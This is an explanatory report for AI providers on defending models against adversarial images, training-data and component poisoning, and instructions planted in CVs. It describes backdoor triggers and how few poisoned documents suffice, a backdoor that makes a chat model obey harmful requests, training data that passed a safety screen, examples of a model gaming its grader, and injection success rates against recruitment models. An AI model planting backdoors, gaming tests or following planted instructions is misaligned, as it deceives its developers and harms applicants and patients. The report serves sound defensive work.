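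Smoothing also guarantees only that the answer stays the same. If the software misses a tumour on the original scan, smoothing can certify that it will also miss the tumour on slightly altered versions of the scan.

#### What smoothing costs

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the scan harder to read. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), raising the noise from 0.12 to 3.00 increased the average radius of correctly classified images from 0.34 to 1.80, while the share of correct answers fell. Noise could hide a small tumour at a much lower level than it would hide a large one, so the provider should measure sensitivity separately for small tumours.

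The software also has to run the model hundreds or thousands of times for each scan. That delay may be acceptable when a radiologist will read the scan the next day, but not when a car is approaching a junction.

Smoothing's main advantage over other methods with guarantees is that it works on large models. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that certification of models for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was previously intractable. Some alternatives give absolute guarantees but can greatly reduce accuracy. One such network on RobustBench is provably right on 32.24% of CIFAR-10 images for any change up to 8/255, but it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

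### Input cleaning

Input cleaning is meant to remove the harmful change before the scan reaches the model. The software may blur or compress the image, or have a generative model redraw it without the suspicious noise. Cleaning is attractive for a system already in use because the provider does not have to retrain the classifier.

Cleaning is not guaranteed to stop every attack. An attacker who knows how the software cleans images can search for a change that survives the cleaning. Cleaning can also remove what the software is meant to detect. A few bright specks on a mammogram might be noise or an early sign of cancer, and a generative model trained mostly on healthy tissue might redraw them as healthy tissue.

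Published comparisons are less useful for judging cleaning methods than for judging adversarial training. The leaderboard by Croce and colleagues generally excludes defences that use randomness, run an optimisation loop or give attackers no useful gradient, because these often obstruct the standard attacks without making the model much more robust. Many cleaning methods have at least one of these features. Absence from the leaderboard is therefore not evidence that a cleaning method fails, but the provider has to supply its own evidence that the method works.

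### Detection and abstention

A detector checks a scan for signs that someone has altered it. If it finds any, the software can abstain and pass the scan to a radiologist, who may see the tumour without difficulty.

Detecting attacks may work well for medical images. *LatAtk*, a paper on attacks against these images, cites earlier findings that they are easier to attack than ordinary photographs, but that the attacks are also easier to detect because they change large areas outside the diseased tissue. The paper presents an attack that concentrates on the diseased area, so a detector that relies on changes elsewhere may soon be out of date.

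*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a method for detecting manipulated X-rays and other radiological images. The method disturbs each image and compares the model's predictions before and after. The disturbance may stop a finely tuned attack from working, but a real tumour usually remains visible. The method needs no extra training, and its developers report "unusually high detection rates", even against attackers who know the model. They could not construct an adaptive attack that defeated it, and conclude that medical systems could use neural networks "without fear of data falsification".

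That conclusion goes too far, because the developers' own failure to defeat their detector is weak evidence that nobody else can. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) as Hard as Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) also gives a theoretical reason for caution, and newer work on detectors, such as *Learning to Verify* (2026), still cites it.

Suppose a system accepts and correctly classifies an original scan, and either rejects or correctly classifies every version of it altered by up to some distance. Tramèr showed how to turn this system into a classifier that never needs to reject a scan altered by up to half that distance:

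1. Take the altered scan and search all images within half the distance of it.
2. Stop at any image the system accepts, and use its answer.

The search must succeed because the original scan is one of those images, and the answer must be right because every image in the search lies within the full distance of the original. The search would take far too long in practice, so the proof does not rule out a good detector. But the best classifier on RobustBench correctly classifies only 73.71% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, so a detector that seems to solve nearly the whole problem should be doubted as much as a classifier that seems to do so.

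False alarms are the main ongoing drawback of using a detector. Suppose an intruder alters 10 of 10,000 scans, and a detector catches 90% of the altered scans and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The radiologists receive about 109 flagged scans, of which nine are altered. They might start to dismiss the warnings, so the provider should agree with the hospital on how many extra scans its staff can read.

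### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the answers of several models. This helps only if one attack doesn't fool them all, which is hard to ensure because attacks transfer between models. In the pathology study, Wang and colleagues also computed noise patterns against several models at once. These patterns did less damage to each of the models they were made for, but transferred more evenly to models outside the group. A vote among three undefended models is therefore weak protection.

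Combining a defended model with an accurate undefended one is more promising. On the CIFAR-10 dataset, MixedNUTS, a two-network system listed on RobustBench, is 95.19% accurate on unaltered images and 69.71% accurate under attack. A single defended network of the same design as the one in MixedNUTS scores 93.25% and 70.69%. The combination therefore gains almost two percentage points on unaltered images and loses about one under attack, but the provider has to run and maintain two networks. Neither system's accuracy under attack is guaranteed.

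### The price in clean accuracy

Most of these defences make the model worse on ordinary scans, at least to some degree. Researchers disagree about whether this is unavoidable.

#### The argument for a trade-off

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that there is a trade-off between robustness and accuracy in a simple setting. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) gives a numerical example in which one strong feature gives the right answer 90% of the time and many weak features are each very slightly correlated with it.

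Each of 10,000 weak features averages 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A single feature is nearly useless for telling the classes apart, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01. The two classes are therefore 20 standard deviations apart on that average, and a classifier that uses it is almost never wrong.

An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.2 moves the average from 0.1 to −0.1 and makes this classifier wrong almost every time. The same shift barely affects the strong feature, whose value is 1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 90% of the time, with or without the attack.

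Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier in this setting with 99% clean accuracy has at most 9% accuracy under attack, whatever its design. In the tumour software, the strong feature might be a visible mass, and the weak features might be thousands of faint tissue patterns that no radiologist would notice. Ignoring those patterns makes the software safer from attackers but discards real information.

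#### The replies

The loss of accuracy depends on how often the strong feature is right. If it were right 99% of the time, relying on it alone would lower accuracy by one percentage point instead of ten. Larger models and more data may help a network find better features of this kind.

Results on CIFAR-10 support this reply. Bartoldson and colleagues used a larger network and 300 million synthetic images to reach 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under attack, both well above the figures for Madry and colleagues' model. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports further gains on both measures when a classifier also learns from the internal features of an image generator.

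Scaling up training alone will probably not make models as accurate as humans under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance with 2024 methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 powerful chips. Better methods could change that estimate.

Part of the remaining gap may come from the images rather than the model. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best model got wrong. From their answers, the researchers judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the original object. Without those images, the model's accuracy under attack rises to 79.49%. Three people is a very small sample, but the finding suggests that changes within a limit of 8/255 can alter what a small picture shows.

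#### The best figures in 2026

Researchers were still using RobustBench in November 2026, when *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) included 17 RobustBench models in its tests. The table compares the leading defended models with the best undefended ones. The figures for ImageNet and for undefended models come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

| Task | Largest change per pixel | Clean accuracy, defended | Accuracy under attack, defended | Clean accuracy, best undefended |
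|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The ImageNet figure for accuracy under attack may be slightly too high. The model uses MeanSparse, which filters small variations inside the network. On CIFAR-10, a MeanSparse model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to the defence. The leaderboard may also be incomplete, because Bunzel found in July 2026 that its newest model dated from 2024.

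The measured loss of accuracy from a defence depends on which undefended model is used for comparison. On CIFAR-10, the leading defended model is 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the undefended model on RobustBench, which is smaller and was trained on far less data. The defended model is 5.8 points less accurate than the best undefended model and makes more than 12 times as many mistakes. Bunzel also compared defended models with undefended ones of exactly the same design and found average losses of 4.0 to 14.0 points, depending on the task. These averages include older models, and newer ones tend to do better.

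The provider cannot tell from these figures how much sensitivity its model would lose on its own scans if it added a defence. To find out, it should train the same model with and without the defence, on the same data, and compare the sensitivity of the two.

#### Is the defence worth it?

Suppose adversarial training lowers the tumour software's sensitivity on ordinary scans from 90% to 87%. With 1,000 tumours in 10,000 scans, the software misses 30 more tumours even without an attack. In the earlier example, an attack on 200 scans caused 144 extra misses. If the defence prevented three quarters of those, 108 fewer tumours would be missed in each such attack.

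On these invented figures, the defence reduces total missed tumours only if an attack of that size affects more than about 28% of batches of 10,000 scans (30 ÷ 108). Attacks are probably much rarer than that, so the provider might do better to keep the more accurate model and focus on stopping intruders. The case for the defence is stronger if it reduces accuracy less or if attackers can reach the inputs easily, as they can with a public website that accepts photographs.

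The count gives equal weight to every missed tumour. A provider may reasonably give more weight to a deliberate attack on a chosen patient, and Article 15(5) requires resilience in any case. But Article 15 also requires accuracy, so a provider should not accept a large loss of accuracy on ordinary scans merely to have a defence against altered ones.

### Do small changes describe real attacks?

Adversarial training and smoothing usually assume that the attacker can change each pixel, or the whole image, only slightly. This assumption makes the mathematics manageable, but real attackers limit themselves to such small changes only when they have a reason to.

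An intruder in the hospital has a reason to keep the change small if a radiologist also examines every scan, because an obvious change would attract attention. If the radiologist sees only the scans that the software marks as suspicious, nobody looks at an altered scan that the software fails to mark, and the change can be as large as the intruder likes. The hospital's routine therefore determines whether the provider's limit on the size of the change makes sense.

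A change to an image can be large and still look natural. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) describes using an image generator to make clinically plausible alterations, and recommends testing medical software against these as well as against pixel noise. Its check of whether the alterations looked realistic was preliminary and needs more radiologists. The paper also names realistic points of access for attackers, such as the systems that process images and the connections between them.

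| Attack | Does a small-change defence cover it? | What else can help |
|---|---|---|
| Faint noise on a scan | Yes, within the tested or certified limit | Protecting the scan in transit |
| A generated alteration to an X-ray | Often not | Protecting the scan in transit, a radiologist's own reading |
| Another patient's scan in place of the original | No | Checking the patient's identity and the scan's origin |
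| A sticker or fake sign on the road | Usually not | Maps, other sensors, repeated looks |
| Hidden text in a CV | No | Comparing the extracted text with the visible page |

A digital signature protects against the scan attacks in the table, regardless of their size. The scanner signs each image, and the software rejects any image that no longer matches its signature. The model stays the same, so its accuracy does not fall. The defence fails if the intruder controls the scanner or has stolen its signing key, and it cannot help when the attacker changes the object itself. For the hospital, the signature is the better first investment, with a more resistant model as protection if the signature fails. A car cannot use this defence because the scene in front of it cannot be signed.

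## Protecting training data and ready-made model components

A hospital that digitally signs every scan can still get wrong answers if someone poisoned the software's training data or a ready-made component before the hospital bought the software. The poisoning need not leave any trace in the scans the hospital sends, so most of the defence falls to the provider.

### How poisoned samples change a model

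The program that trains a model treats every example as correct, so an attacker who controls some of the examples controls part of what the model learns.

The simplest way to poison training data is to attach wrong labels. If an attacker labels tumour scans "clear", training pushes the model towards labelling similar scans "clear". A radiologist who rereads the scans can find these errors.

Crafted samples are harder to find because their labels are correct. An attacker can alter a healthy scan very slightly so that the model's internal representation of it resembles that of a particular patient's tumour scan. A radiologist would still label the altered scan "clear", but training on it teaches the model to associate that representation with "clear". The model may then label the patient's tumour scan "clear" too, even though nobody has altered that scan.

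To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small bright mark in one corner, to some of the tumour scans and labels them "clear". Suppose the training data include 10,000 tumour scans and the attacker marks and relabels 250 of them. Only 2.5% of the tumour scans are then mislabelled, but these include every scan with the mark. The model can fit every example by learning to flag tumours unless the mark is present.

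#### Damage that tests reveal and damage they miss

Some attackers want to make the model worse for everyone. Relabelling 4,000 of the 10,000 tumour scans would probably lower sensitivity enough for the provider to notice, as long as the test scans have correct labels. If the provider draws its test scans from the same poisoned collection, some of the model's mistakes will match the wrong labels and count as correct. Test scans should therefore come from a separate source, or a second radiologist should label them.

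Poisoning aimed at one patient, or at scans with a trigger mark, can go undetected even in a much larger test, because the extra scans are unlikely to include that patient or mark.

### How a ready-made model brings the problem along

Many providers fine-tune a model that someone else has trained on a large general dataset, meaning they continue its training on a smaller set of their own examples. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes how clinical researchers share pre-trained language models, partly because training one from scratch takes a lot of computing power.

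Fine-tuning mostly corrects behaviour that the new examples contradict. If none of the provider's own scans contains the mark that triggers the backdoor, the model does not learn from them to ignore it, and the backdoor can survive. A provider can therefore sell a poisoned system even if its own data is clean.

An attacker may not need the original training data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues implanted a false fact in an existing medical model, and the error spread to related answers (*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, 2024).

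One poisoned component can also reach many products. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical scenario in which an attacker poisons a medical model at its vendor and affects 50 to 200 institutions at once.

### How much poison is enough?

#### Medical misinformation in training text

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues tested how false medical text in training data affects a model's answers. The US patient safety site PSNet (2025) summarises the study, and the technology news site TechSpot gives more detail on its design. The researchers chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation, then used it to replace 0.5% or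 1% of the material on one of the three fields in copies of the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Models trained on these copies gave more false answers on the targeted topics and more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

When the researchers then reduced the misinformation to 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. That figure is hard to interpret without the error rate of a model trained without the misinformation, which TechSpot does not report. But NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, describes the increase in the risk of medical harm as significant.

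The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, so a provider choosing a base model by score would have had no reason to reject them. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes from the study that benchmark results cannot be the main evidence of safety.

#### About 250 documents

The medical study measured poisoned text as a share of the training data. On that basis, it estimated that a similar attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) would take 40,000 articles, which a language model could write for less than $100.

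Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a backdoor can need far fewer poisoned documents. They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each contained a trigger followed by gibberish, so that the model would learn to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

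The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an existing chat model, so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data.

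The two studies' numbers probably differ so much because clean text rarely contradicts a backdoor. Adding clean documents lowers the poisoned share of the whole collection, but every document with the trigger is still poisoned. False medical claims have to compete with true statements on the same subject, so their share may matter more.

Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, so nobody should assume that 250 CVs would teach recruitment software to favour one applicant. Abtahi and colleagues are less cautious, concluding from a review of 41 studies that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health care AI regardless of the size of the data set, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. A provider should treat that range as a reason to investigate small numbers of bad samples, not as a safe limit for a different model and task.

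#### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Clean data can fail to dilute poison, and tests for poison can also mislead. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows why testing a suspicious batch by training a model on that batch alone can give a provider false reassurance.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. They added a white patch to 500 training images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". They also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. After training, the network called 9.8% of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with the patch a "7". When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. Without the patch, the network called at most 0.3% of the test digits a "7".

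In the first training set, every image of a digit from 0 to 4 had a patch and was labelled "7", so the network could learn to associate that label with the digit's shape as easily as with the patch. The clean images ruled out the shape, leaving the patch as the reason for the label.

The researchers express this idea in a simple formula:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

L is the share of the planted behaviour that appears when the trigger is present, nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, and n꜀ is the number of clean ones. q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger.

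With the researchers' illustrative constants (a = 50, c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data. It rises to 63% with 5,000 closely matching clean examples and to 76% with 100,000. If the clean data is unrelated to the poison, so that q = 0, L stays at 3%.

A similar effect appeared in a language model, Qwen3-8B. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming the test used to judge its work, under an instruction to do so. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave harmful or otherwise unwanted answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the same instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the training examples were poisoned, the rate was 15.7%. These are the highest rates each run reached, averaged over three runs.

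The experiments used only small models, and the effect required a minimum number of poisoned examples however much clean data the researchers added. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier work in which clean data weakened the poison. A provider can't know in advance whether clean data will weaken it, so it should test a model trained on the complete mixture as well as one trained on the new batch.

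### Measures under the Act's five verbs

CEN-CENELEC list measures against data poisoning separately from measures against model poisoning. This separation is useful because a provider can inspect its own training scans but may never see the data used to train a model it bought.

#### Prevent

A provenance record shows where an item came from and what has happened to it since. For a training scan, it should name the hospital, the scanner, the date and the person who chose the label, and list later changes such as cropping. For a ready-made model, it should name the supplier, the exact version, the training data the supplier declared and any fine-tuning by others.

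Such a record is of little use if someone can change the files without anyone noticing. The provider can prevent this in four steps:

1. The supplier calculates a hash for each file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one pixel or parameter changes.
2. The supplier lists the hashes and signs the list with a secret key.
3. The provider checks the signature with the supplier's public key.
4. Before every training run, the provider recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list.

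If the provider crops or relabels scans, it has to create and sign a new list. Otherwise an attacker could tamper with the files between the first check and the training run.

A signature does not reveal poisoned samples added before signing, so the provider also has to consider who can contribute. Abtahi and colleagues mainly consider insiders such as radiology technicians, who can add bad samples during their normal work without access to the model's code. Limits on contributions should be absolute numbers, because the number of poisoned samples can matter more than their share of the dataset. In a collection of a million scans, a limit of 0.1% per person allows each person to add 1,000, four times the 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues' attack.

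Text from the web needs different precautions. NYU Langone describes how an attacker could hide a fake article in a page's code and publish it just before a known collection date. A provider can discard text that a human visitor would not see, and compare copies of the page from different dates.

Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify the source of an example, such as templates or tags, before mixing data from several sources. For scans, this would mean cropping out hospital stamps and scanner marks. In one of their experiments, the planted behaviour disappeared when they removed the trigger from the training data, but they have not tested this as a defence against an unknown trigger.

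#### Detect: checking the data

An outlier check looks for samples that do not fit. A tumour scan labelled "clear" stands out if most similar scans are labelled "suspicious". The check is weaker against crafted samples, which have correct labels, and against triggers too small to affect the comparison.

Such a check can be useful without being perfect. Suppose 250 of 100,000 training scans are poisoned, and the check flags 90% of them along with 1% of the clean scans. Radiologists then have to reread about 1,220 scans. If they recognise every poisoned scan they reread, 25 poisoned scans remain in the data, which may be too few to plant a backdoor. But an attacker who knows the check will choose samples that pass it, so the detection rate may fall below 90%.

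For text, many developers use automatic screens that look for harmful content. Several studies from autumn 2026 found gaps in them:

- Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, report that training data written by an AI model passed a safety screen and still made a small research model misaligned, meaning that it behaved in ways its developers did not want. The screen resembled one that the AI company Anthropic uses in production. The test was deliberately one-sided, because the AI model could practise against the screen, and Anthropic uses other defences as well.
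- *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes two screens applied to collections of false statements. Neither flagged more than 2.25% of any collection, and neither could distinguish the version that misaligned a model from a similar version that did not.
- *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) warns that screening sample by sample may not be enough, because data that is harmless in its original context can still cause unsafe behaviour.

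A filter that checks examples one at a time can't detect harm that arises only from a combination of examples. Methods that predict what a model will learn from the data are more promising. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a filter that uses such predictions to choose which examples to drop. On a conversation data set that had already passed OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data, this filter often reduced misalignment further.

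#### Detect: tracing influence

An influence check looks at what a training sample does to the model. If the program takes one training step on a sample z, the loss for some other case t changes by approximately:

change in L(t) ≈ −η × ∇L(t) · ∇L(z)

Here η is the step size, ∇L is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and the dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two gradients and adding the results. Suppose the software wrongly labels a scan showing a tumour as "clear", and the provider calculates the loss as if "clear" were the right answer. Training on samples with a large positive product lowered that loss, so it pushed the model towards the mistake.

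In a model with two parameters, gradients of (0.5, −2) and (1, −1) have a dot product of 2.5, so a training step of size 0.01 on that sample lowers the loss for the wrong answer by about 0.025. The calculation is the same for a real model with millions or billions of parameters.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) applies this kind of method to language models. It reports that examples with very different content can push a model in the same direction, so the method can find harmful examples that look benign, which a developer can then remove before training.

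Influence checks are especially useful after an incident, because the provider needs something to trace, such as a known mistake or a set of unsafe answers. The effect of a poisoned sample can depend on the clean data around it, so the provider should run the check on a model trained on the full mixture.

#### Detect: scanning a finished model

A provider that buys a model without its training data can only examine the model itself. One kind of backdoor test searches for a small image change that makes the model label many different tumour scans "clear". A model without a backdoor should need a different change for each scan, or a larger one, so a tiny mark that works on all of them is suspicious. The search can miss a trigger that is large, faint or spread over the whole image.

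Another method reads the model's internal values while it runs. Anthropic reported in 2024 that simple probes of this kind could detect when backdoored language models were about to misbehave. The researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, so the result doesn't show how well probes find an unknown one. In 2026, Anthropic released AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours, to allow a broader comparison of methods.

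Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing a model with its own earlier versions and with models from other vendors, then having clinicians examine the cases where the models disagree. They have not validated this method, and it would fail if all the vendors had built on the same poisoned component.

#### Respond

A provider that suspects poisoning should first stop using the suspect data for training. It should keep the data and the affected model as evidence, because deleting them would make it impossible to trace the cause. It can then use the provenance record to find which other models used the same source and which hospitals have them.

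In the meantime, the hospitals can safely go back to the previous version only if the provider trained it before the poisoning. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detection commonly takes 6 to 12 months and sometimes years, partly because privacy rules limit comparisons between patients and hospitals. These estimates, which are not measured delays, suggest that a provider should keep clean copies of its models and data for well over a year. If no trustworthy version exists, radiologists may have to read the scans without the software.

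#### Resolve

Training a poisoned model on more clean data does not reliably repair it. In the tests by Souly and colleagues, a backdoor weakened only slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps on clean data, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. Anthropic found in 2024 that hidden behaviour could survive safety training. In the medical study, neither further tuning nor better instructions undid the damage.

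The dependable repair is to retrain from a trusted copy, without the suspect data:

1. Find the last model and data set from before the suspect source entered.
2. Check their hashes against a signed list stored separately from the training system.
3. Remove everything from the suspect source, including samples that look normal.
4. Retrain, and repeat the tests for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

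If a ready-made model was already poisoned when the provider obtained it, the provider has to go back to an earlier clean version or replace it. Fine-tuning the same model again would leave the cause in place. A replacement may have different weaknesses, so earlier test results do not apply to it.

#### Control

Some poisoning may escape every check, so providers also have to limit the harm it can do. They can release a new version to one hospital first, and require approval before new data is used for training. A radiologist who reads every scan independently will still catch some of the tumours the software has been trained to miss.

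Alber, Yang and colleagues built a check that compares a language model's medical statements with a database of established medical relationships. It works with any language model because it examines only the answers. According to NYU Langone, it caught 91.9% of the malicious content in a simulation. At that rate, it would miss about 81 of every 1,000 harmful answers. A hospital also needs to know how many correct answers it flags.

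Defences against poisoned documents that a system fetches while in use have more in common with protection from planted instructions.

### Voting over separate slices of data

The checks described so far offer no guarantee against poisoning. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a method with a guarantee that holds for a limited number of poisoned samples. The method divides the training data into separate slices, trains one model on each slice and returns the answer that gets the most votes.

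A fixed rule assigns each sample to a slice based only on its content. Adding or removing a sample therefore changes only one slice, one model and at most one vote.

Suppose 250 models examine a scan, and 150 vote "suspicious" and 100 vote "clear". In the worst case, each poisoned sample makes one model switch from "suspicious" to "clear", which reduces the gap of 50 votes by two. After 25 poisoned samples the vote is 125 to 125. If ties go to "suspicious", the answer is still the same, so it can withstand 25 samples. If ties go to "clear", it can withstand only 24. As a formula:

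tolerated samples = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

The winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂. The term t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Altering a sample counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one slice and may add the new version to another, so the same vote withstands only 12 altered samples.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the attack works only with poisoned training data. A mark that fools clean models by itself is an adversarial example, which voting over slices doesn't prevent.

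#### The cost in clean accuracy

Each model is trained on only a fraction of the data, so it learns less. The table gives results from Levine and Feizi. The last column shows how many training samples can be added or removed while the method still guarantees a correct answer for at least half of the test images.

| Task | Slices | Clean accuracy | Tolerated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
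| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,000 | 44.52% | None |

More slices raise the maximum possible tolerance, which is half the number of slices. But on hard tasks, the models become so weak that their votes split and the guarantee shrinks. With 1,000 slices of CIFAR-10, fewer than half of the answers are right even without an attack.

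The tumour software would face the same problem. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned samples, it would need at least 500 slices of training data, each used to train a separate model. With 10,000 training scans, each model would get 20, about two of them showing a tumour. A million scans would give each model 2,000, which is more realistic, but the software would still have to run 500 models on every patient's scan.

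*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later strengthened the method's guarantee somewhat by reusing each sample in several models in a controlled way. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both the original method and this version come within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if its conjecture is true and the individual models learn as much as possible from little data. Large improvements would then have to come from better learning within each slice of the data.

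#### When only the labels are in doubt

Accuracy falls much less if the provider can trust the images and needs to protect only against changed labels. All the models can then share what they learn from the full set of unlabelled images, and each uses only the labels in its own slice. With 50 slices of CIFAR-10, this version is 90.89% accurate and withstands 25 changed labels for at least half of the test images. With 1,000 slices, it is 89.02% accurate and withstands 392 changed labels by the same measure.

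This suits a provider that receives signed scans directly from hospitals but pays outside contractors to label them. The signatures protect the images from tampering on the way to the provider, and the vote limits what a dishonest contractor can do. If the provider later discovers 25 false labels, it has to retrain at most 25 of the models.

A provider might start every model from the same bought-in component to raise accuracy. If that component has a backdoor, all the models may inherit it and vote for the same wrong answer. The guarantee covers only changes to the data divided into slices, so it would not apply to this attack.

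## Protecting systems built on language models from planted instructions

Recruitment software built on a language model can follow an instruction that an applicant has hidden in a CV, even if the provider has checked every training sample and every bought-in component. The applicant does not need to tamper with the model, because its developers trained it to follow instructions.

### Why a language model follows planted text

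Recruitment software built on a language model combines the employer's instructions, the job advertisement and the text of the CV into one prompt. The model processes this prompt as a single sequence of tokens and calculates each word of its answer from the whole sequence. It normally has no separate input for data, unlike a database, which can receive a command and its data separately and so need never execute what a visitor types into a form.

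Developers mark where the instructions end and the document begins, but the marks are tokens in the same sequence as the text they separate. The model has learned from examples to treat the text after the marks differently. This makes it less likely to follow instructions planted in a document such as a CV, but it can still follow them.

The effect of hidden text in a CV depends on how the software scores applicants. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* describes two methods. Some programs turn the CV and the job advertisement into lists of numbers and measure how similar they are. This calculation does not follow instructions, but skills listed in hidden text can still raise the similarity. Other programs prompt a language model for a recommendation, which both instructions and skills in hidden text can influence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that keyword matching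 is one reason more than 90% of the manipulated CVs they found contained no instructions.

### Direct and indirect injection

Under CEN-CENELEC's definitions, an instruction hidden in a CV is usually indirect prompt injection, because the employer's software reads it later. The same CV could count as direct injection if the applicant uploaded it to a chatbot that answers at once. A provider can defend against a direct attack by restricting or blocking the user, but in an indirect attack the user is the employer, who is the victim and may never see the planted text.

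Retrieved material can also require defences against data poisoning. Suppose the software looks up the employer's hiring policy in a shared folder, and someone adds an instruction to favour one university. This is indirect prompt injection, but CEN-CENELEC also count tampering with retrieved data as data poisoning. The provider should therefore control who can edit the folder and keep a signed copy of the policy. The provider cannot protect a CV in this way, because the applicant is entitled to write it.

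### How far a planted sentence can move an applicant

Baxi and colleagues had two language models rank ten invented CVs for an IT support job. In each of 100 rounds, one CV contained an extra sentence that either praised the applicant as exceptionally well qualified or told the model to rank the applicant first. In some tests all ten applicants had five years of experience, and in others five of them had ten years. The table shows how many places the applicant with the extra sentence gained on average.

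| Applicant with the extra sentence | Model | Praise | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal applicants | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| One of ten equal applicants | GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Stronger applicant in a mixed group | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Stronger applicant in a mixed group | GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Weaker applicant in a mixed group | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
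| Weaker applicant in a mixed group | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 2.6 |

The researchers understate the result for commands with DeepSeek-V3.2 when they conclude that weaker applicants can "occasionally" overtake stronger ones. If the model normally ranked the five stronger applicants first, a weaker one started in eighth place on average and could gain at most seven places. A gain of 6.5 places would put that applicant ahead of nearly everyone.

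The benefit shrank as more applicants added the sentence, because they were competing for the same top places. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the benefit was close to zero once about eight in ten applicants added it. Honest applicants can still lose a lot, though Baxi and colleagues did not measure this effect. For example, if eight of ten equally strong applicants cheat and take the top eight places, they gain only one place each on average, but the two honest applicants fall by an average of four. Only about 1% of real CVs are manipulated, so most cheats have few rivals, which is when the method works best.

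#### False facts can work better than commands

In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, some in more than one setting, on 150 applicant-job pairs drawn from real LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements. Each model rated the applicant as no match, a potential match or a strong match, and an attack counted as successful if it raised the rating.

False notices that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements succeeded in 81.2% of cases on the small model Qwen3 8B with reasoning switched off. Invented work experience succeeded in 46.2%, commands in 32.5% and hidden keywords in 22.5%. Based on the prompt alone, acting on a false notice is consistent with the employer's instructions.

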